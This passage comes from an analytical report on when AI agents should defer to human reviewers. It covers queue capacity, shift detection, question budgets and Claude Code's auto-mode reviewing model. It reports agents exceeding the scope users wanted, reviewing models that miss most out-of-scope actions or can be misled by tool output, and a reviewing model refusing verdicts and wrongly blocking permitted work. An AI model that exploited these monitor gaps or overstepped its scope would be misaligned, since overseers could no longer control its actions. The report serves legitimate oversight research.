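The same team may also have to correct the agent's mistakes. If correcting an error takes as long as three reviews, the 16 errors a day in the home market add 48 reviews' worth of work to the 200 deferrals, bringing the team close to capacity. Under Bartolucci and Vivo's condition for stabilising an overloaded team, the agent, which handles 80% of requests, would then have to handle at least 79.8%, up from 75% without the corrections.

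Corrections also make the workload less predictable. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few tasks come back for correction and take much longer. Waits are longer with AI than without it unless the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time.

The economic limit assumes that the shop could go back to having people do everything, but a team of this size doesn't have the capacity. At a deferral rate of 80%, the agent loses $80 a day by that calculation, but switching it off would make the backlog grow by 750 requests a day instead of 550.

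### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays in answering them added to the congestion. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes.

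Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each request for confirmation may well have been sensible. But a team sized for average demand relies on the cars needing help at different times, and a power cut makes them all need it at once.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. If each request took a minute, which is a guess, they could answer 1.4 requests per car per hour, but they would need 21 minutes to clear 1,500 simultaneous requests. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often remote staff step in. Outsiders therefore can't work out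 how close a fleet is to its limit.

### Learning to defer under workload limits

Much of the research on learning to defer assumes that a person is always available and assigns a fixed penalty to each deferral. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) instead limits how many cases each person can receive in a given period, such as a working day. The length of the period matters because a monthly limit can miss a backlog on a single day. If an agent defers 200 requests on each of 19 days and 800 on another, the total of 4,600 is within the refund team's monthly capacity of 5,000. But the team can handle only 250 requests a day, so 550 are still waiting at the end of the busy day.

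In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied social media platforms, where reviewers can see only a tiny share of posts. In spring 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million each. Platforms typically send a post for review if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds, which floods reviewers when many borderline posts arrive together and leaves them idle when few do. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post for review only if the loss that review is likely to avoid exceeds the delay it will cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

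The same reasoning lowers the refund agent's threshold. If one more deferral delays the requests behind it at a total cost of D, the threshold falls from 0.9 to

1 − (L + D) ÷ E

When D is $4, the threshold is 0.70. Beyond that, the agent should decide even the hard requests itself, although it gets 30% of them wrong.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best policy has this form, with a threshold that depends on the backlog and the time remaining. They tested the policy on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical questions, with simulated experts who always answered correctly. Taking the queue into account made no difference when an expert could answer every question before the next arrived, but it generally reduced the loss by a wide margin when experts were slower.

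These rules protect the reviewers by letting the agent act on cases it would otherwise defer, which works only if the agent can tell which of those cases are safest to keep. After the shift at the ten river stations, the model could no longer identify the days that most needed a person. Yu and colleagues also tried reviewing exactly half of the days there, chosen by estimated savings, with reviewers who were right 95% of the time. The average cost was the equivalent of 1.773 reviews a day, only 5% less than the 1.865 for full automation.

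### When more questions catch less

A backlog can reduce scrutiny even if nobody is tired. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a rational reviewer weighs the benefit of each check against the delay it causes, and approves a draft unread if its chance of error is below a threshold. That threshold rises with congestion. In one example, it rose from 11% to 33% when risky drafts became more common.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for human fatigue in the deferral rule. It uses simulated reviewers whose accuracy first rises and then falls as they handle more cases. In one set of image classification tests, the reviewers' accuracy peaked at 80–100% and fell towards 40–50%, while the AI's stayed at 65%. A system that counted how many cases the person had already handled was more accurate at every level of coverage than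 systems that assumed constant human accuracy. The fatigue curves are assumptions, though, and the people sorting galaxies for Pesenti and colleagues showed no such decline over 150 decisions.

The catch rates from Anthropic's experiment give a rough idea of when asking less often would catch more. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that people catch 17% of dangerous actions when an agent asks rarely and 5% when it asks about everything. (These are the testers' rates early and late in a session, not at different frequencies of asking, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.) If a filter selects a few requests for people to see, and these include a share s of the dangerous ones, people catch 17% × s of all dangerous actions. This is better than asking about everything when

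s > 5% ÷ 17%, or about 29%

A filter that includes 60% of the dangerous actions gives an overall catch rate of 10%, twice as good as asking about everything.

Asking less often doesn't help in itself. If the agent asked about one action in ten at random, people would catch only 1.7% of the dangerous ones. A filter can also get worse in an unfamiliar setting. If it flagged 20% of the dangerous actions instead of 60%, people would catch 3.4% of all dangerous actions, and the user would be better off seeing every prompt.

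Extra questions improve oversight only if the share of dangerous actions that people see rises proportionally faster than their attention falls. Widening the filter to show people 75% of dangerous actions instead of 60% is worthwhile only if they still catch at least 13.6% of those they see. Ancker and colleagues estimated that clinicians' acceptance of reminders dropped 30% with each additional one. If that held however many reminders there were, clinicians would accept the most in total when shown roughly three per visit.

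A filter that flags 60% of dangerous actions could block everything it flags instead of asking people to approve it. If people approve most of what they see, blocking would stop about six times as many dangerous actions, but it would also stop the safe actions that were flagged. People would then be useful mainly for releasing those safe actions. Claude Code's newer default works roughly like this, but Anthropic says it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An unfamiliar project that triggers many blocks could therefore leave the user facing frequent approval prompts again.

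### How the limits move

The table shows how the limits change when one condition changes. The first two columns give the highest deferral rate the refund desk can sustain. The third gives the share of dangerous actions that a filter must include to do better than asking about every action.

| Change | Economic limit | Capacity limit | Filter must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% | 29% |
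| Errors cost $50 instead of $20 | 60% | 25% | 29% |
| Reviews take 2.5 times as long and cost $5 | 91% | 10% | 29% |
| People get 5% of the easy requests wrong | 85% | 25% | 29% |
| People catch 50% when asked rarely, 40% when asked about everything | 75% | 25% | 80% |

Slower reviews raise the economic limit on deferrals, because each case the agent handles itself saves more, but they lower the capacity limit, because reviewers run out of time sooner. A new setting could easily slow reviews, since unfamiliar cases take people longer too.

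Human error makes the agent look better by comparison, but only errors on the cases it handles affect the break-even coverage. People would make the same mistakes on the deferred cases with or without the agent. Errors on the deferred cases matter for a different decision, which is whether to defer them at all. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the condition for an agent whose chance of being right is p and reviewers who leave a share h of cases wrong:

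p < 1 − h − L/E

If the refund reviewers got 20% of the hard requests wrong, the limit would be 0.70, and passing those requests to them would save nothing. If h and L/E add up to one or more, no review is worth paying for.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of unreliable reviewers on the river model. The model was right on 93% of the deferred days, so deferring should raise accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than that. In simulations, deferral lowered overall accuracy when reviewers were right 90% of the time and raised it when they were right 95%.

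When reviewers were right only 70% of the time, the deferral policy that allowed for their mistakes had a daily loss equivalent to 1.56 reviews. The loss was 0.60 for a fully automatic policy that issued a warning whenever a missed warm day was too likely. When an agent is unsure, taking a cautious action like this, if one exists, can be better than asking an unreliable reviewer.

### When errors would be catastrophic

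When an error would be catastrophic, deferring is often the right choice in any single case. Chow's threshold approaches one as the penalty for an error rises. When Yu and colleagues raised the penalty for missing a warm day from the equivalent of one review to 500 reviews, their learned policy went from deferring on 1.7% of days to 44%.

But that doesn't make the agent worth running. Suppose the refund agent deferred 99% of requests and never made a mistake on the rest. For each request, it would save two cents in reviews but cost 40 cents to run. If the stakes require a person to decide nearly everything, it is cheaper to leave the agent out.

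The agent can still be worth running when people make every decision, if its preparatory work makes reviews easier. If its notes cut the cost of a review from $2 to $1.50, the saving exceeds its running cost. Many useful tools work this way. But the saving has to come from work that reviewers no longer need to do, not from their approving proposals unread.

The objection also assumes that deferring is safe. If people approve 95% of dangerous commands when an agent asks about everything, asking prevents few catastrophes. Waiting can also do harm, as it did for the ambulance in San Francisco. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users have enough attention for this as long as such changes are a small part of what they see.

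### Whether early questions pay for themselves

An agent that defers too much at first might learn from the answers, so it can be well worth running at a loss for a while. In the new market, the refund agent loses $80 a day, or $2,400 over 30 days. If the answers then brought its costs down to their level in the home market, it would save $880 a day and recover the loss in three days.

Whether that happens depends on what the agent learns. Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns how accurate a fixed model is at each level of confidence. By their formula, over a run of 100,000 requests with a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm would need about 270 reviewed cases from a group that the agent gets 98% right before trusting the agent on that group. The total loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, so the loss per case shrinks towards zero. On the medical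 questions, where the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, taking that confidence at face value led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their algorithm.

This kind of learning would fix a refund agent that underrates itself on easy requests. It wouldn't help the agent with accurate scores, which defers the hard requests because it gets 30% of them wrong. For that agent to get better at deciding them, someone has to use the answers to retrain it or rewrite its instructions.

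The agent also depends on the queue to learn, because it finds out whether it was right only after someone reviews a case it deferred. If a few lucky answers make it overconfident, it stops asking and never discovers the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore have their agent assume the lowest accuracy consistent with the answers so far, which makes it ask most at the start. If the refund agent began by deferring all 1,000 requests a day in the new market, the team would answer 250 a day, about 50 of them easy. Collecting 270 answers on easy requests would take more than five days, and by then about 4,000 requests would be waiting. Lykouris and Weng avoid this by allowing only one case at a time to join the queue just for learning.

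All of these methods, like Plaut and colleagues' proofs, assume that reviewers' answers don't get worse as the questions accumulate. But an agent asks the most questions in its first weeks, so that is when its reviewers are most likely to tire. If they approve dangerous commands without reading them, the agent will learn that those commands are acceptable.

Agents also don't stop asking early questions on their own once the questions have served their purpose. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and began adapting them to the size of its fleet only after the power cut.

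## Ways to keep deferral useful after a shift

Someone has to notice that the setting has changed before anyone can adjust an agent to it. The deferral rate is the easiest signal to watch, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

### The deferral rate as an alarm

At the refund desk, the agent normally defers about 10 of every 50 requests. In the new market, an agent with accurate scores would defer about 40 of every 50, so the shop could spot the change in under half an hour. Smaller changes take longer to detect. To tell a deferral rate of 25% from one of 20%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the change, the shop would need about 590 requests.

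*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes a detector based on this idea. The detector uses source cases to find ten thresholds, at which the model would handle from about 10% to 90% of cases. For each threshold, it calculates a lower limit on source coverage that holds with 99% confidence. It then measures coverage at all ten thresholds on the latest window of cases, averages any shortfalls below the limits, and raises an alarm if the average is too large under a statistical test.

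They tested it on ImageNet photographs that they had rotated, shrunk or made noisy, and on photographs from other collections. With a standard image classifier, the AUROC for telling shifted windows from ordinary ones was 0.78 for windows of 10 photographs, 0.88 for 20 and 0.95 for 50. The best rival methods reached 0.87 for windows of 50.

The detector responds only to drops in coverage, so it would miss the overconfident refund agent, whose coverage rises to 100% in the new market. Adding upper limits would fix this, but no limit on coverage would catch the reversed rule on opened software, which leaves the deferral rate unchanged.

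Later methods try to detect only harmful changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's expected loss has risen too far above its normal level. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) substitutes estimated errors for the unknown real ones and calibrates its alarm to limit false positives.

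Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) also estimate errors in *Suitability Filter*. They train a small model on cases from the original setting to predict, from a classifier's confidence signals, whether each answer is right. The filter averages these predictions over the new cases and approves the classifier only if its estimated accuracy is not significantly worse than before. In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, accuracy fell by more than three percentage points about 8,400 times, and the filter approved the classifier in none of those experiments.

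The filter needs confidence signals that still work in the new setting. If it relied on the refund agent's inflated scores, it would estimate the agent's accuracy in the new market at 95.6%, up from 92.4%, and approve it, even though the true accuracy is 75.6%. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a limit on wrong approvals unless the predictions are close to calibrated in both settings. More generally, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites research showing that nobody can reliably estimate accuracy after a shift without assumptions about the kind of shift.

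### Checking decisions the agent made alone

Detecting confident errors requires knowing the correct answers to some requests. Suppose the shop picks 20 requests a day at random from those the agent handled, has a reviewer decide them again for $40, and raises an alarm if the agent got three or more wrong. The table compares this audit with signals that don't require correct answers.

| What has changed | Deferral rate | Average score | Chance of an audit alarm on the first day |
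|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0.924 | 0.7% |
| More hard requests, accurate scores | 80% | 0.756 | 0.7% |
| More hard requests, scores too high | 0% | 0.956 | 90% |
| New rule on opened software | 20% | 0.924 | 55% |

The audit has a better than 90% chance of detecting the new rule within three days. It doesn't detect the change with the agent that has accurate scores, because that agent's decisions are as good as before, but the deferral rate already reveals it.

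The reviewer must know the new rule and should decide each request before seeing the agent's answer, to avoid anchoring on it. Checking only deferred cases misses the errors, which are in the cases the agent handled itself. An agent that learns only from deferred cases, like the one Saketos and colleagues propose, therefore also needs random audits.

### Rejecting a whole setting

A developer can also decide once whether an agent should work in a new setting at all. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled source cases and unlabelled new ones, and either rejects the new setting or accepts it and supplies a classifier. With high probability, it must satisfy two conditions:

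- soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate in the new setting is at most ε
- completeness: if the cases in the two settings have the same distribution, it accepts

As in Goldwasser and colleagues' work, the basic version assumes that one rule from a known class gives the correct answers in both settings.

One of their tests is for rules that separate cases with a straight line. Suppose the shop grants or refuses refunds according to a line on a chart of price against days since purchase, and its records narrow the line's position to a thin band. The learner counts the new requests that fall inside the band. If there are few, every line that fits the records gives the same answer on nearly all new requests, so the learner can safely accept. A more general test compares the averages of the features, and of their products, in the two settings. If enough of these match, a suitable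 formula fitted to the old cases will also work on the new ones.

Rejectron has to solve a search problem that can be intractable even for simple rules. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan's tests run much faster for straight lines and decision trees, but only if the source cases follow a convenient distribution such as a bell curve, which a shop's refund requests probably don't.

Without an assumption of this kind, rejecting whole settings is no easier than rejecting single cases. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient method for rejecting whole settings can be converted into an efficient one for rejecting single cases. The converted method divides the possible cases into regions and defers the regions made up almost entirely of new cases. For straight lines, they show that a learner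 can avoid the difficulty if, before it sees the new setting, it can ask for the correct answers to cases it chooses.

Rejecting everything is sometimes the cheapest choice. The agent with accurate scores loses $80 a day in the new market after running costs, so the shop should switch it off there. But if half of the 800 foreign requests were easy, deferring case by case would cost $1,440 a day, compared with $2,000 for rejecting the whole market. A learner can also meet both conditions while rejecting settings where the agent would have done well, because completeness requires acceptance only when nothing has changed. Rejection works best as a check before launch, while the people who would do the work are still in place.

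### A new threshold from a small sample

If the agent goes ahead, a small labelled sample from the new setting can show which scores to trust. If the agent has accuracy p on a group of cases and the shop checks n of them at random, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose the shop checks 50 of the hard requests that the overconfident agent scored at 0.95, and finds that the agent got 35 right. The standard error is 6.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 57% and 83%. Even the top of that range is below the threshold of 0.9, so the agent should defer every request with that score. The check costs $100, and the overconfidence was wasting $3,200 a day.

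When an accuracy is close to the threshold, it takes far more checking to tell which side it is on, but a mistake does less damage. The middle column gives the sample size at which the 95% margin of error equals the accuracy's distance from 0.9.

| True accuracy | Cases to check | Loss per request if the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | $4.00 |
| 80% | 60 | $2.00 |
| 85% | 200 | $1.00 |
| 88% | 1,000 | $0.40 |

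The same approach can give work back to an underconfident agent. If it gets 29 out of 29 easy requests right, the shop can be 95% confident that its error rate on them is below 10%, because an agent with a 10% error rate would get all 29 right less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). An agent that is 98% accurate has only a 56% chance of passing this test, so the shop may prefer to check 46 requests and allow one error, which raises that agent's chance of passing to 77%.

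A new threshold can't separate easy requests from hard ones if they have the same score. The shop could divide the requests by product or country, but each group needs its own sample, and checking 50 requests in each of ten groups would cost $1,000. Fine-tuning the agent for cost-sensitive escalation, or training a controller on intervention outcomes, changes more than the threshold but needs more data. A sample also goes out of date when the setting changes again.

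### Weighted and adaptive conformal prediction

Ordinary conformal prediction fails in the new market because the calibration cases are mostly easy, which makes the cutoff too low when most requests are hard. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects this by weighting each calibration case by how common such cases are in the new market relative to the calibration data. Easy requests fall from 80% to 20% of the total, so each gets a weight of 0.25, while hard requests rise from 20% to 80% and each get a weight of 4.

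The cost of weighting is a smaller effective sample. The usual estimate, which *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) uses as a check on reliability, is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

With 80 easy calibration cases and 20 hard ones, the effective sample size is 100² ÷ 325, or about 31. The 20 hard cases have most of the weight, so the 100 cases provide only about as much information as 31 would without a shift. The method in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark abstained so often because it ran short of relevant cases in this way.

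The method needs no labels from the new setting, but Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that the relation between cases and correct answers must stay the same and the weights must be very accurate. A change in the returns policy violates the first requirement. If live plants never appear in the old records, no weight can make up for their absence. Pournaderi (2026) adds in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn, so the sample actually drawn may do worse. A stricter target can give a guarantee that holds for most samples, but it also makes the sets larger and the agent defer more.

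Gibbs and Candès' own method adjusts the permitted failure rate as answers arrive, and needs no assumption about the shift. After case t, it sets

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss)

where α is the target failure rate, γ is a small step size, and "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and their step size of 0.005, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005.

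They prove that over T cases, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) ÷ (γ × T)

which here is 181/T. After 1,000 requests the difference could still be as large as 18 percentage points, and getting it below one point takes about 18,100 requests. In tests on stock prices, the failure rate stayed close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed version failed badly for some stocks. Even so, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes most existing methods as slow to adapt.

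With stock prices, the right answer becomes available every day without a reviewer. A refund agent would need a reviewer to decide every request, including those it handled, and then there would be no reason to have the agent. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) develops a version for partial feedback. But when feedback is rare, the gap can be large over short runs, according to *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), which applies an adaptive method to robots that ask a person for help. At the lowest threshold tested in that paper, the robot asked 70–80% of the time even before anything had changed.

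The guarantee doesn't limit deferral either. The refund agent acts only when its set contains exactly one decision. If nine sets in ten contained both decisions and the tenth contained neither, the method would meet its 90% target exactly and the agent would defer every request.

### A budget of questions

Another remedy is to limit how often the agent may ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a limited number of optional questions per conversation and tells them to use those questions where the answer would change what they do. Required steps, such as confirming a consequential action, don't count towards the limit.

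When an agent can ask only a limited number of questions, confidence alone is a poor guide to which actions it should ask about. Suppose a coding agent can ask five questions a day. In one day it makes 95 file edits, each with a 10% chance of an error that costs $5 to undo, and five database changes, each with a 2% chance of an error that costs $10,000. If it asks about the actions it is least confident in, it asks about five file edits, which have a combined expected loss of $2.50. If it asks about the actions with the greatest expected loss, it asks about the five database changes, which have a combined expected loss of $1,000.

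*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends requiring human decisions according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable. This should work better after a shift than a rule based on confidence, because deleting, paying and publishing are usually recognisable in any setting. It can still fail, though. Anthropic lists an agent's mistaken belief that a shared resource is only for testing as one cause of dangerous actions, and this is an easy mistake to make in an unfamiliar system.

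The agent must also ask before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that asking after an irreversible action notifies the human but gives them no control over it.

A budget protects reviewers but doesn't reduce the number of cases that need them. In the new market, the agent with accurate scores needs to defer 800 requests. With a budget of 250, it would have to decide 550 hard requests itself, and the day would cost $3,880 before running costs, nearly twice as much as having people do everything. An agent that keeps exhausting its budget probably needs more reviewers or a smaller job. There is little evidence about how large a budget should be. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats escalation as a use of limited human attention, but its results on fatigue come from a model rather than real reviewers.

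### Asking about plans

An agent can ask one question about its plan instead of dozens about the steps, and Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single actions. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later command. Plans are also least reliable in unfamiliar settings, where the agent may discover halfway through that the situation isn't what it assumed. It then needs to ask again, at least when the change affects something irreversible.

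*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns how often to ask. In one test, a simulated user's 95% approval rate led the agent to skip approval for low-risk plans, but it still had to ask about plans involving security-sensitive files or other serious risks. Those exceptions are worth keeping because a high approval rate may only mean that the user has stopped reading the plans. If the agent treated that as trust, it would ask for less review from users who were already reviewing the least.

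### Letting a model review first

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to review actions in place of the user. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every subscription plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Read-only actions and edits inside the project go ahead without review. For most other actions, the second model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. It approves most actions after a quick check and reasons at more length about the rest.

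When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article, that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions under auto mode as it did under the previous default.

In Anthropic's first tests, which used its own employees' work, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

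Anthropic later compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged manual approval sessions.

This is encouraging, but Anthropic did not assign sessions to the two modes at random, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. An engineer interviewed by Vorwerck switches out of auto mode whenever a session involves production infrastructure, where serious harm is most likely.

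The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode produced 63 harmful sessions out of 10,000. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the comparison can't show how much harm auto mode prevents. The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence that the model catches more than people do, at least for clearly dangerous commands.

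### Is the reviewing model reliable in unfamiliar settings?

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates when the limits of a request are unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for work such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up files. The requests stated the goal clearly but left out details such as exactly which items the agent could change. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because the model never reviewed edits inside the project, which made up 37% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did review, the model missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the work was deliberately ambiguous.

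*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three products on the same requests. During the tasks, the reviewing models approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. They blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones, so they showed no clear ability to tell the two apart. The Claude Code figure is especially uncertain because it is based on 24 actions. In three rounds of decisions on those same actions, the model approved 13, 10 and 16.

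A more capable reviewing model didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more cases than before. Claude Code missed only one of the 24, but that was because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to give a verdict in the second stage of review, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The main difficulty was missing information. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating such limits and had the products judge the same actions again, both kinds of error fell sharply.

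| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: before | After | Permitted actions blocked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The stated limits helped the agents too. In 384 new runs, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions, and the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

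Stated limits don't remove every error. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, so a model that can't see the tool output can't identify the job's owner. In a shared test procedure with the limits stated, showing the models that output cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. But tool output may also contain text that misleads the reviewing model, which is partly why Anthropic withholds it. Codex's reviewing model approved 16 of the 30 actions that it judged the user had probably not authorised, because it rated the risk as only medium.

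Wrongful blocks can also trigger the return to manual approval, which happens after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If 0.4% of reviewed actions were wrongly blocked, an agent taking only permitted actions would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions. At the 37% rate that Yang and colleagues observed for Claude Code during the original tasks, and if blocks were independent, it would reach three in a row after about 30 reviewed actions.

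These tests cover one family of tasks, and none directly compares familiar projects with unfamiliar ones. But unwritten local rules are a large part of what makes a workplace unfamiliar, and a reviewing model can't enforce rules it has no access to. A single question at the start about what the agent may change could prevent many errors and needless blocks later. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether agents can get good answers to that question. They took their rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, but a person new to a project may not know who owns which files.
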